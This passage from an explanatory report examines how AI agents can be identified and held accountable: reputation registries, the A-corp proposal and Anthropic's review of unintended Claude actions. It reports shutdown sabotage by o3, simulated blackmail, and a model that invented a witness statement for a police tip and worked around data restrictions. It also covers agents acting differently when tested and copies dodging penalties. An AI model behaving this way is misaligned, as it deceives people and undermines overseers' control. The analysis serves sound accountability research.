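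Other measures protect the records themselves. The public log can hold a *hash*, a short code computed from a document, while the document stays with the company. Anyone who later receives the document can check it against the hash. The chain could also use a different identifier for Tally at each service, encrypt the trace so that only an auditor can read it, or replace its agents' names with a meaningless number before a request leaves the company. The chain would keep the list that connects the number to Ines, Tally and payment-1.

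These replies are convincing when the company that keeps the list is honest and easy to find. If it loses the list or refuses to open it, an outsider has only a number they can't trace to anyone. MJ Rathbun's operator would presumably have been willing to keep such a list but not to show it to anyone. For payments and other consequential acts, it would be better for an independent body to hold the record linking the number to a responsible person or company, and to disclose it only under set conditions, such as a court order.

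Changing identifiers at every service also has a drawback. A dealer who wants to know whether Tally pays its bills could not connect today's order with Tally's earlier dealings elsewhere.

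## Reputation registries for AI agents

A reputation registry would let the dealer make that connection. It gives an agent one public identifier and attaches to it the ratings of people and programs that have dealt with the agent. The best-known one for AI agents, ERC-8004, runs on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a public record that many computers keep jointly so that no single company can rewrite it. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis proposed the standard in *ERC-8004* in August 2025. It is still a draft, but its identity and reputation registries now run on more than twenty networks, according to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026). The designers withdrew a third registry, meant for independent checks of an agent's work, so that they could rework it.

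### Who controls an identifier

Suppose the bakery chain registers Tally. The identity registry creates a unique digital token, and the token's number, say 5120, becomes Tally's identifier. Whoever holds the token can change the link to a file describing Tally, choose the account Tally uses to sign messages, and transfer the token to someone else.

Suppliers' ratings are attached to Tally's agent number, so they go with the token if the chain sells it, as Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Identity Registry* explains. The registry clears the signing account, so the buyer has to name a new one before anyone can sign as agent 5120. But the buyer can take over Tally's record without its weights, instructions or memory. The designers rejected non-transferable tokens because some transfers are legitimate, for example when one company takes over another's working agent. A later proposal, *Trustless Agents Plus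 (TAP)*, would use non-transferable tokens.

A supplier can search the public record for past transfers but could still miss a change of control. Under ERC-8217, another draft Ethereum standard, whoever owns a second token controls the agent, so control can change while the agent's ownership record in ERC-8004 stays the same.

If the chain keeps the token and replaces Tally's model, nothing in the registry has to change. A developer raised this problem in the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, pointing out that the language model is not part of the agent's registered identity. An owner can name the model in the description file, but the registry does not check the file's claims. According to Ethereum's specification, the standard "cannot cryptographically guarantee that advertised capabilities are functional and non-malicious".

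### The registries in 2026

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every ERC-8004 registration and rating on three networks up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registrations, but most were placeholders. Only 3 per cent on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base had a valid description file that listed a way to reach the agent. The data company ASPERN counts 941,317 registrations, of which 22 per cent have a readable description.

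Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, found that 1,816 of the first 10,000 identifiers had a new owner within about two weeks. Many of these transfers may not have been sales, since some platforms register agents in bulk and pass the tokens on to users. Xiong and colleagues traced one account on Base that had given away 6,909 of its 6,975 tokens.

The ratings were worse evidence than the registrations. At least 98.7 per cent on each network came without proof of a payment or a task. Anyone can rate an agent except its owner and those the owner has authorised, but an owner can get around this rule by opening another account. Xiong and colleagues looked for reviewers whose accounts had received their first funds from a common source. They flagged 73.5 per cent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6 per cent on Base. A common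 source does not prove that one person controls the accounts, because unrelated people may buy their first coins from the same exchange. But the largest groups also gave the same scores and labels to long lists of agents. Without the flagged reviewers' ratings, 86.8 per cent of the rated agents on Base would have none.

Combining the ratings is also difficult. The same field can hold a score out of 5, a score out of 100 or an agent's revenue in dollars, and the registry's summary function takes a plain average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to 0. Even with ratings capped at 100, the median agent needed only one more perfect rating to reach an average of 90. On Base, posting a rating cost about a quarter of a cent.

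The standard requires anyone who requests a summary to choose which reviewers to count, and its designers expected other services to rate the reviewers. They did not intend the raw average to be used as a final judgment. Xiong and colleagues found that these reviewer-rating services did not yet exist. They recommend fixed scales, proof of a real transaction and a limit on the influence of each person or company, however many accounts it has. These changes would make the ratings more honest, but even honest ratings of Tally's old model would be weak evidence about its new one.

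### How reputation supports cooperation

Hu and colleagues argue that badly designed scores are only part of the problem. They describe reputation as a feedback loop in which an agent acts, others judge its actions, and those judgements add up to a reputation. If the reputation is good, more people find the agent credible, trust it and give it work, which produces new behaviour to judge; if it is bad, the agent loses work. Ratings therefore punish as well as inform strangers, as when Uber removes a driver whose average falls too low.

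The loop works only if enough people know each other's records. Hu and colleagues cite a condition from Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, who study the evolution of cooperation. Suppose that helping someone costs the helper *c* and gives the other party a benefit *b*. Everyone helps, except that they refuse anyone they know to be a cheat, and the chance of knowing a partner's record is *q*. An honest party pays *c* and receives *b*. A cheat pays nothing and still receives *b* from those who don't know its record, or (1 − *q*)*b* on average. Honesty pays better when

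*b* − *c* > (1 − *q*)*b*, which simplifies to *q* > *c*/*b*.

Suppose careful work costs an agent's operator €10 and is worth €40 to the customer. Cheating is then unprofitable only if the chance that a customer knows the agent's record exceeds 0.25 (10/40). If 80 per cent of customers look up records, the chance is well above that threshold. But if three-quarters of cheats start using new registration numbers, customers recognise a cheat only 20 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.25), and cheating becomes profitable.

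Customers could respond by distrusting every newcomer. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick proved that when new names are free, no arrangement does better than making newcomers "pay their dues", for example by accepting poor terms until they have a record. If a cheat can gain €30 and then start again under a new name, the dues must cost every newcomer, including honest ones, at least €30.

When names are easy to create, people can also fake praise. In a *Sybil attack*, one party creates many identities that vouch for each other. Alice Cheng and Friedman proved that no useful scoring rule can prevent this if it considers only the pattern of ratings and ignores who gave them. Roughly, an attacker can use fake accounts to copy the whole network of ratings, with a fake agent in the position of the best real one. The proof does not cover a mill that counts only ratings from suppliers it already trusts,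 but such a mill learns little about agents those suppliers have never used.

### Four features of language-model agents

Hu and colleagues think four features of language-model agents break the loop. They call such agents "dissociative", by analogy with dissociative identity disorder.

- *Changeable parts.* Identification schemes attach to what Hu and colleagues call the container, such as an account or a registered name, but behaviour depends on the configuration inside it, which the operator can change.
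- *A shifting persona.* Hu and colleagues cite a study in which merely assigning a persona made a model's output up to six times as toxic.
- *Detachable memory.* If someone writes into an agent's context that it has been to jail, it may produce contrite text, but the lesson disappears when the context does.
- *Easy copying.* An operator can delete an agent with a bad record and start an identical one in seconds. Someone else can train an imitation of a trusted agent on its answers.

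They match these features to eight preconditions for a working reputation system.

| Precondition | What it requires | Features said to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | Old ratings still apply to whoever earned them | Changeable parts, easy copying |
| Behavioural continuity | Past behaviour predicts future behaviour | Changeable parts, shifting persona |
| Iteration | The same parties expect to deal again | Changeable parts, shifting persona |
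| Memory | The rated party and the community both keep records | Detachable memory, easy copying |
| Observability | Others can see or reliably learn what happened | Changeable parts, shifting persona |
| Sensitivity to sanctions | A bad reputation hurts whoever earned it | Detachable memory, easy copying |
| Costly identity | A new name is expensive | Changeable parts, easy copying |
| Social learning | Others see the punishment and adjust | Detachable memory, easy copying |

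Hu and colleagues argue that the result is a "credibility trap", in which a score looks convincing but has little to do with how the agent will behave. An agent could complete thousands of tiny jobs honestly in a few hours and use the record to win one large job that it then cheats on. They also think that a bad score cannot reform or deter an agent that forgets it and has nothing to lose.

The evidence is stronger for some rows than for others. Changeable parts and easy copying are plain facts about software. On persona, Hu and colleagues rely partly on the doubtful identifiability scores from *Agent Identity Evals*. They also overstate the point about memory, since a lesson can last if the operator keeps the notes, as Tallam's experiment suggests. On observability, software can record an agent's actions far more completely than anyone records a plumber's, but the recorded behaviour may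 be unrepresentative, for instance if the agent acts differently when it recognises a test.

### A score that outlasts its model

The Beta reputation system, a standard way of scoring from past results, shows how much a change of model can matter. Its score is

(successes + 1) ÷ (successes + failures + 2).

The added numbers stand for one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so an agent without a record scores 0.5. The formula estimates the agent's chance of success next time, assuming this chance never changes.

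Suppose Tally has handled 98 orders correctly and 2 incorrectly. Its score is 99/102, or about 0.97. The chain then installs a cheaper model that handles 60 per cent of orders correctly. After *n* more orders, the expected score is (99 + 0.6*n*) ÷ (102 + *n*). It reaches 0.9 after 24 orders and falls below 0.9 after the 25th. By then the new model has failed about ten suppliers, each of whom saw a score of at least 0.9 before dealing with it.

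A longer record makes this worse, because the score takes longer to reflect a change in the agent. An agent with 980 successes and 20 failures would keep a score of at least 0.9 for another 264 orders, even if about 106 of them failed.

One remedy is to give older results less weight. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, 2026) describes Cairn, a reputation platform that uses a version of the Beta formula in which ratings lose weight over time. If, for example, each new result reduced the weight of all earlier ones by 5 per cent, the score would never reflect more than the equivalent of 20 orders. A long record of 98 per cent success would then give a score of about 0.94, and the new model would bring it below 0.9 after three orders on average. But a single chance failure by the old model would also bring it below 0.9.

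### Constraints set beforehand

Hu and colleagues conclude that regulators and developers should constrain agents before they act and stop relying on ratings after the fact. They propose three mechanisms. *Configuration binding* ties an agent's identity cryptographically to its model, instructions, tools and memory, and any change triggers a new evaluation and resets its reputation. *Real-time monitoring* compares the agent's actions with a declared specification. *Automated intervention* restricts or stops the agent when it departs from that specification.

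A limit set beforehand can protect people from an agent nobody has met. If the bank will release no more than €500, that is the most the chain can lose, whatever a supplier thinks of Tally. However, the same limit would apply to a good buying agent and a bad one, so it does not help the chain choose between them. Customers will still want to know how each has performed. Monitoring also raises a privacy problem that Hu and colleagues pass over too quickly. They reply to the objection about surveillance that agents have no privacy interests of the relevant kind, but the people whose errands the agents run do have such interests.

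### Replies to the argument

The conclusion seems too strong given configuration binding, which ties ratings to a configuration and resets them when it changes. A reset makes sense only if the ratings were useful before the change, and for a fixed configuration they can be. Binding restores persistent identity and much of behavioural continuity, because old results then come from the system that will do the next job. It does not make a new name harder to get or change who suffers from a bad rating. A fixed configuration can also behave differently in different settings, so a record of small flour orders would still be weak evidence about large payments.

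Resets also penalise improvement. If the chain installs a better model, Tally's score drops from 0.97 to 0.5, and it takes 32 successes in a row to recover. To avoid this, an operator might keep an inferior model or hide the change. Someone also has to decide which changes trigger a reset. If every new note in memory does, Tally never accumulates a record, but if notes don't, the operator could use them to change Tally's behaviour without a reset.

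Deposits can make it expensive for an agent to take a new name. The agent's operator lodges money and forfeits it if the agent cheats. If cheating would gain €300 and victims can prove it half the time, the deposit has to exceed €600 to make cheating unprofitable. Deposits also restore sensitivity to sanctions, as long as the money belongs to someone who minds losing it. Hu and colleagues accept that large enough deposits could make Sybil attacks uneconomical, but object that this replaces reputation with economic regulation. That distinction may not matter to the mill. More practically, a deposit doesn't show whether an agent is competent, and someone trustworthy has to decide when to take the money.

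If operators bear the consequences of bad ratings, the feedback loop regains persistent identity, iteration, memory, sensitivity to sanctions and social learning at the operator's level. The chain persists from one model to the next, remembers complaints, expects to buy flour again, loses money when mills refuse to deal with it, and can learn from what happens to other operators. Tally doesn't need to fear a bad rating, because the chain can respond to one by changing Tally's instructions or going back to the old model.

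Hu and colleagues answer that this works only while there is an operator to hold responsible. As agents delegate to other agents, the nearest human may take the blame for something they could neither understand nor control, and some agents may have no human principal at all. This is a good objection to relying on operators everywhere, but the reply still holds for ordinary businesses like the bakery chain. The difficulty can also arise when an agent does have an operator, as in MJ Rathbun's case, where the victim could not find the operator.

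Brands are the best evidence that reputation can survive changing parts. A hotel can replace its whole staff over ten years and keep its good name. Hu and colleagues argue that corporate reputation rests on human beings, since shareholders lose wealth, executives face prosecution and employees lose their jobs. But a company that runs an agent has the same kinds of people. A brand restores the agent's persistent identity and sensitivity to sanctions. It also discourages the company from changing the agent's name, because customers would have to learn to trust the new one.

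It restores behavioural continuity only if the company maintains its standards. A hotel usually replaces its staff a few at a time, and those who remain train the newcomers, but Tally's model changes all at once. To deserve its old score, the chain would have to test the new model on past orders before switching, and keep the old one if the new one did worse. An ERC-8004 token could carry the name of such a brand, but the account that holds the token need not belong to a company that a customer could find or sue.

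## The proposal to give AI agents a corporate identity

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel and colleagues propose that AI agents should eventually do business only through registered companies, which a customer could find and sue. They call such a company an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Humans would own it and AI agents would run it.

### Which AI approved the route

The proposal gives the example of an imagined household whose assistant, a future version of Claude, makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant also consults a service built on GPT-7 and works with small, cheap Qwen agents that examine nearby routers. The Qwen agents consult MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced mapping service. At some point an agent enters default passwords, and the household starts to use its neighbours' networks, including a defence contractor's. When the FBI comes, Claude,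 GPT and the household's Alexa all report that they kept within their instructions, and MeshBoost claims that its AIs only relay what users supply.

Arbel and colleagues use the term *thin identity* for a link from an AI's action to a responsible human or organisation. With this link, the FBI would know whom to interview, much as the police can trace money more easily because banks must identify their customers. *Thick identity* means distinguishing the AI agent itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals. The FBI would then know whether the Claude copies, the Qwen agents and MeshBoost's AIs were one wrongdoer or several.

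Thin identity is difficult partly because anyone who uses an agent risks liability for what it does, so even an honest user may prefer an agent that is hard to trace. Starting a new agent is also far easier than stealing a human identity.

### The limits of human liability

Some legal scholars think thin identity is all the law needs. Arbel and colleagues disagree, partly because an agent's owner may be abroad, dead or unable to pay. They also think the law must deter AI agents directly, as it does employees. In their example, courts could hold only Wal-Mart liable after one of its employees went on a murderous rampage. Holding Wal-Mart liable would be useful if a manager had encouraged the killings or ignored warnings. Usually, though, only the employee knows the plan and can easily call it off, so the law threatens the employee with punishment too. Similarly, an AI agent's owner can't check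 every decision without losing the benefit of delegating.

To argue that agents pursue aims nobody gave them, the proposal cites simulations in which leading models attempted blackmail, and a 2025 version of ChatGPT that flattered users and reinforced paranoid ideas. Both are good evidence that owners cannot predict everything an agent will do, but weaker evidence that an agent has goals that outlast its task. An agent would need such goals for the threat of a later fine to matter to it.

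The Wal-Mart comparison also understates what liability for owners can do. If owners had to pay for every loss, even those they couldn't have prevented, some would use fewer agents or give them safer jobs, and victims would still receive compensation. Such a rule may be unfair to careful owners, but it doesn't require anyone to find out what an AI agent wants.

### Anna and Betty

Arbel and colleagues illustrate the need for thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does something wrong, everyone blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care about her sister, punishing Anna has no effect on Betty, so the law has to tell them apart.

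Now suppose that both twins are happy as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her own money before a court can seize it, because Betty can then go on pursuing what they both want. Only a punishment that reaches both twins would deter them, so the law should treat them as one agent. Arbel and colleagues conclude that sanctions must follow the structure of goals. They mention a case in Brazil in which a DNA test could not show which of two identical twins was a child's father and neither would admit it. The court ordered both to pay child support.

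If the bakery chain forked Tally, the copies could resemble either pair of twins. If both copies wanted only that somebody buy the flour, suspending one would not deter the other. If each wanted to be the one that bought it, they would be rivals.

Evidence about how models treat their own copies is limited. In July 2025 the research group Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model resisted less when told to let "the machine" shut down rather than "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often when the prompt added that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. This inference is weak because it relies on one added sentence, which also made the shutdown sound permanent.

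### Six obstacles to counting agents

Arbel and colleagues list six reasons why it is hard to find the groups of AIs that share goals.

- *Swarms.* The seventeen copies could be one agent or seventeen.
- *Coordination between models.* Claude, GPT-7 and Qwen come from different developers but can work together closely enough to look like one agent.
- *The Ship of Theseus.* Someone may replace an agent's weights, instructions and context one at a time, as MJ Rathbun's operator did with its models.
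- *Rapid creation and destruction.* Some agents last for one small task and others for years, so no single timescale suits them all.
- *Copying.* A developer may copy only the weights, or the instructions and conversation as well, and two copies may each inherit a different part of the original's psychology.
- *Limits on observation.* Anyone with access to the weights can look at them, but nobody can read an agent's goals from them. Two agents may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

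A-corps are meant to remove the need to solve these problems case by case. The law would recognise the company and leave the AIs inside it to organise themselves.

### How an A-corp would work

Suppose the bakery chain's owners set up an A-corp for Tally.

1. They register it under their own names. A later change of owner takes effect only when the register records it, as with a sale of land.
2. They give the A-corp some money, say €20,000. It can own property, make contracts, sue and face lawsuits in its own name.
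3. Tally, as manager, receives a private cryptographic key. The register publishes the matching public key, which others use to check Tally's signatures.
4. Tally gives its sub-agents tokens with narrower permissions. One may compare prices but not buy anything, and another may spend up to €100.
5. Before accepting an order, the mill's software checks the certificate that comes with it, and any spending limit, against the register.

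An act is legally the A-corp's if and only if it carries a valid certificate. An ordinary company can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee acted outside the job, but an A-corp could not, because its AI agents would have no legal existence of their own.

Payment-1's token in the mixer purchase also narrowed a permission as it passed down a chain. The A-corp adds a company with money behind it and a public register where strangers can check the permission. The technology is familiar, since web browsers check certificates billions of times a day. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that govern themselves through software.

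Some people would rather deal anonymously, so Arbel and colleagues want the law to require agents to register and businesses to check the agents' credentials. A business that failed to check could share the liability. They also don't want users to have to identify themselves for every purchase. They compare the credential to a credit card, whose holder the bank identifies only if the law compels it to. This privacy conflicts with a public record of owners, because any shopkeeper could look up who owns an agent.

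In the household story, signed tokens would help the FBI if the agents had used them to approve the route. But an agent can get into a neighbour's router that has a default password without presenting a certificate. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car wouldn't have asked for one either, because they never chose to deal with the car's owner. In such cases investigators would still need ordinary logs to connect the act to an A-corp.

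### Incentives, selection and a single agent

As described so far, the A-corp provides only thin identity. For thick identity, Arbel and colleagues rely on the self-interest of the AI that holds the key. If it gives broad permissions to an AI with different goals, that AI may spend the A-corp's money or expose it to lawsuits. The keyholder therefore has reason to share control only with AIs whose goals match its own. A-corps whose keyholders choose badly will run out of money and close. Arbel and colleagues argue that, over time, the remaining A-corps will each behave like one agent with coherent goals, even though no human has looked inside them.

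The proposal depends largely on agents needing what the A-corp owns. Almost any goal requires money or permissions, and an AI cannot run without computing power. This argument is sound in general, but it applies best to an agent with a long-term goal and its own budget. A sub-agent like research-1 runs for a few minutes on computing power that somebody has already paid for, so the A-corp's bankruptcy a month later would not affect its task.

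The A-corp's money belongs to its human owners. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that the owners could take out all the money and close the company if the AI manager's goals differ from their own. They suggest that the owners of a successful A-corp might instead let the AI spend some of the money on its own goals, as a sort of salary. Without this salary, a fine threatens the agent only if its goal depends on the business doing well.

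Agents must also respond to the threat of a loss. As evidence, Arbel and colleagues point out that agents already change course when a tool fails or a machine is too slow. They have also built an online simulation that shows language models changing their choices as legal penalties change. This is reasonable evidence that a model will consider a penalty in its context. It is weaker evidence that an agent would look for a penalty nobody has mentioned, or give up a task due today to avoid a fine next year.

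The weakest assumption is that a keyholder can tell which other AIs share its goals. Arbel and colleagues cite three studies of introspection, including one by Plunkett and colleagues (2025), as finding that language models can reliably discover their own goals. But *Strangers to Themselves* found that what models say about themselves is generic. Even accurate introspection would tell a keyholder only about exact copies of itself. Arbel and colleagues give the example of two Claude threads, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen. Both might be satisfied with any flight, or each might insist on its own destination. They expect the keyholder to give the other thread small permissions at first, watch what it does and gradually extend those permissions. That is sensible, but it could fail with a model that behaves well in small tasks or under observation and differently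 elsewhere.

Selection is supposed to correct such mistakes. An A-corp whose managers fight over its money does seem likely to fail, as many human firms do, but it may harm people first, and new badly organised ones will keep appearing. Suppose owners register 20 badly organised A-corps a month, and a tenth of the existing ones fail each month. Their number would settle at about 200, because 20 would then fail each month while 20 new ones were registered. Selection also favours A-corps that keep their money, and these may not have a single goal. A company can survive for years with feuding managers if its product sells or a rich owner covers its losses.

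A-corps would probably push agents with long-term goals towards working as a unit. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that thick identity will simply emerge.

### Crime and anonymous companies

The legal scholar LoPucki (2018) argues in *Algorithmic Entities* that algorithms controlling companies would have their greatest advantage in crime. An algorithm has no body, so it is harder to catch and impossible to punish, and it can copy itself or readily sacrifice a copy. LoPucki imagines one that matches hired killers with customers and launders its fees through layers of shell companies.

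In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern showed that anyone can, without any new law, in effect give an algorithm legal personhood by putting it in control of a limited liability company. Most American states sell anonymous companies, so the police may be unable to tell when no human controls one. States also compete for registration fees, and LoPucki points out that a company can move quickly to a more lenient jurisdiction.

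Arbel and colleagues answer that A-corps would put their owners on record, and that governments could deny unregistered agents access to American markets and computing power. LoPucki's evidence does count more against anonymous companies than against A-corps. But a criminal would have no reason to register an A-corp while anonymous companies remained available, so the reply works only if registration is compulsory and other countries don't offer a way around it.

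In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, announced a plan for "non-human corporations" run by AI agents or robots, with human shareholders optional. Milei called limited liability a precondition for their existence, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*. By early July the government had sent Congress a bill. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reported that the bill still requires a human to be answerable for the company's debts. A company without shareholders might therefore still have thin identity.

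### Liability that should stay with people

A more basic objection is that AI systems should not be liable at all. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that the most important feature of legal personhood is that courts can enforce consequences against the person. Nobody can jail an AI system, so its every action should lead back to a legal person and ultimately to humans. The paper reads the *Moffatt* decision as a direct refusal to treat an AI system as a separate entity.

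An A-corp would make Air Canada's argument in that case partly true. If the airline had run its chatbot through an A-corp with $500, the chatbot's operator would have been a separate legal entity without enough money to pay the $812.02 award. Arbel and colleagues reply that someone who authorises an A-corp to negotiate for them is bound by what it agrees to. That rule would probably cover a chatbot that answers an airline's customers on its website, but it would not help a stranger harmed by an agent working for itself.

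Arbel and colleagues' preference for limited liability is therefore the most questionable part of the proposal. If the chain itself runs Tally, the mill can pursue all of the chain's assets, but with an A-corp the mill might reach only the €20,000. They argue that limited liability would encourage people to register, and that courts can still make owners pay if they underfund an A-corp, use it for fraud or mix its money with their own. They are open to unlimited liability if experience shows that owners need more pressure. An owner who directly orders the wrongdoing would be liable in any case.

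Corporate Crime Reporter's *Corporate Crime Escape Hatch* describes Diamantis's warning that even if liability stays with ordinary companies, they may escape it when an algorithm does the harm. The law finds a company's state of mind by looking at its employees, and there may be no employee with the necessary intention or knowledge. One answer would be to treat the agent's acts and information as the company's own, which would not require the agent to own anything.

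### Thinly funded companies and nothing to lose

How well fines can deter an A-corp also depends on how much it owns, because a court can take no more than that. As with an operator's deposit, the money at risk has to outweigh the likely gain from cheating. Registration fees and minimum funding would make empty shell companies less attractive, but no fixed minimum would be enough to deter every possible fraud.

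The historian Yuval Noah Harari has warned that an AI chief executive facing bankruptcy "would presumably be willing to do anything to avoid that fate" (quoted in Pearson, 2026, *One AI, two AI, red AI, blue AI*). It has no money to lose and no body to imprison. Pearson reports that Salib and Goldstein, two of the three scholars behind the A-corp, would respond by giving it a bank account. The threat of losing that money deters the AI while the account is full, but has little force near bankruptcy, when the account is almost empty and the temptation is greatest. Human managers of failing companies face the same temptation, but they can also go to prison.

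Some readers may doubt that an AI can mind losing money. Arbel and colleagues reply that they assume only that it acts to achieve its goals and can recognise that it will fail without resources, not that it has feelings. This reply is sound for an agent that still needs money to reach its goal, but an agent that has finished its task, or whose goal costs nothing, would still be indifferent to a fine.

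### Concentration of power

If A-corps succeed, AI agents may come to manage a large part of the economy. Arbel and colleagues respond that without A-corps, the profits from automation may go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, exclude them from critical industries, or limit their size until they have a good record. Arbel and colleagues also expect that many A-corps with an interest in peaceful trade would act together against one that turned dangerous.

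These remedies depend on governments staying independent of the companies they regulate. LoPucki lists political campaign spending among the rights an algorithm could exercise through an American company. Legislators would be writing A-corp law from scratch, so they could withhold that right, but they would have to do so before A-corps were rich enough to influence them.

### Personhood in separate pieces

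*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities. Its central idea is that a society can grant some of these and withhold others as needed. An AI might be able to sign contracts and face sanctions without having a vote, and nobody would first have to decide what it really is or whether it is conscious.

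The proposal cites two precedents. Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for damage when the owners are abroad or hide behind shell companies. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without declaring it conscious, partly to recognise that the local Māori people regard it as an ancestor and have a duty to care for it. The ship has responsibilities and the river is owed care, so the two kinds of personhood have little in common.

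Leibo and colleagues are most concerned about an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. They considered requiring every AI to have a human sponsor, but expect AIs without one to be common. An A-corp always needs an owner on record. If the owner died, the shares would presumably pass to the heirs, who might not know what the company was doing.

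The ship is an imperfect model for such an AI because an owner cannot easily replace an arrested ship, but can run another copy of arrested software within minutes. Seizing the AI's money would be more effective. Leibo and colleagues suggest requiring agents to have registered capital or insurance, modeled on the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner could give an enslaved person to trade with. The owner's liability was limited to the value of the fund.

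The proposal also includes two ways of registering agents, which treat copies differently. Under an *individualist* register, each agent has a lasting identifier and only the agent that did the harm is punished, so similar agents carry on as before. A *relational* register defines an agent by its relationships to others, such as its supervisor and organisation. If Tally leaked a price list, its supervisor might also face closer monitoring, and copies made from Tally would inherit its bad reputation. The relational register makes penalties harder to escape by copying, but it could penalise a harmless copy, such as the restored backup that only translates catalogues.

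Leibo and colleagues would judge any such arrangement by its usefulness. The mill, the chain and the developer will often disagree about what is useful, particularly when one of them has to pay, so this pragmatic test replaces a philosophical dispute with a political one.

### A made identity

Alexander and Simon argue that the personas of current language models can show consistent traits across conversations but lack the persistent identity that accountability requires. They distinguish natural persons, whom the state recognises, from corporate persons, which the state creates by registering them and can dissolve. An A-corp would be a corporate person, so it would not need a lasting persona.

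For commitments, a registered identity replaces the question of whether the agent is still the same with the easier question of which A-corp made the commitment. If Tally's A-corp orders flour in March, it still owes the mill in September, even if a new model now holds the key. The mill can collect if it has the registration number and the account holds enough money, without needing a theory of personal identity. Compensation for past harm works the same way.

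Whether an agent's credentials still apply depends on whether it is still the same agent, and a corporate identity doesn't settle that. The registration number, like Tally's certificate, stays valid when the owners install a new model, even if nobody has tested that model.

Deterrence depends on it too. Suppose the chain's owners register two A-corps and put a copy of Tally in charge of each. If the copies want only that somebody buy the flour, they are like the twins who don't mind which of them succeeds. The first company can take an illegal risk, pass its money to the second and go bankrupt. Courts can reverse some transfers made to avoid creditors. But to know whether fining one company would deter the other, a regulator would have to find out whether the two managers share a goal, which is the problem the A-corp was supposed to avoid.

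## Anthropic's reports of unintended actions and the unit that oversight should target

A court can fine an A-corp without changing how its agents behave, so someone still has to decide what to fix after an incident. Anthropic faced that decision in 2026, after its Claude models acted in unintended ways on other organisations' websites. Anthropic had trained the models and was running them, so it was clear which company was responsible.

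### The false homicide tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes Claude models running commands on an outside server, submitting forms on real websites and getting around restrictions on data. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and notified each agency involved. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* (2026), the Trump administration responded by warning AI companies to secure their systems.

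Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one case involving the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page described an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, although the site contained no description of the killer. It left the name blank and submitted the form.

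Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. It attributes most of the other cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task.

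The website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached an investigator. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted, according to *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026). Accounts differ on whether Anthropic told the police on 7 or 8 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, though almost twelve weeks had passed by the time they heard. The tip had no name on it, and the police learned its source only because Anthropic told them.

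### What Anthropic could correct

Anthropic could have directed its response at any of five things.

| Unit | What went wrong | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|
| The single run | It sent the police a false tip | Anthropic told the police, but the run had ended in July |
| The weights | The model was disposed to invent a witness's statement and submit it | Anthropic is changing its training |
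| The configuration | The instructions did not rule out submitting forms | Anthropic built tools that blocked all the reported cases when it tested them |
| The test environment | The model could reach real websites | Anthropic turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations |
| The company's procedures | Nobody noticed the tip for ten weeks | Anthropic is improving its monitoring and moving internal agents to centrally managed infrastructure |

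The response reached all five to some extent, but the correction to the run came too late to prevent anything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that can stop a run while it is happening. It checks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test environment, and if it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. It probably would not have caught the false tip, because the model was supposed to be on the web.

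A change in training normally reaches users through a new model, so customers' agents that run on Haiku 4.5 will keep its dispositions until someone moves them to another model. Retraining Haiku alone would also have missed much of the problem, because other cases involved Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Mythos 5. When different sets of weights have similar faults, the cause may be the methods used to train them all.

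Cutting off internet access was the quickest and broadest correction. It prevents a model from sending a false tip through a police website, even if nobody has found the fault in the model's weights. But it also restricts models that never misbehaved, and it makes evaluations less like ordinary use, which matters because models can behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic says it will keep live access off until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these".

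The restriction doesn't cover everything Anthropic reported, either. One model obtained restricted data during an Anthropic researcher's statistics project, which was internal use, not an evaluation. The move to centrally managed infrastructure should help with internal use. Neither measure applies to customers, who decide whether their agents can use the web.

### What one run reveals about others

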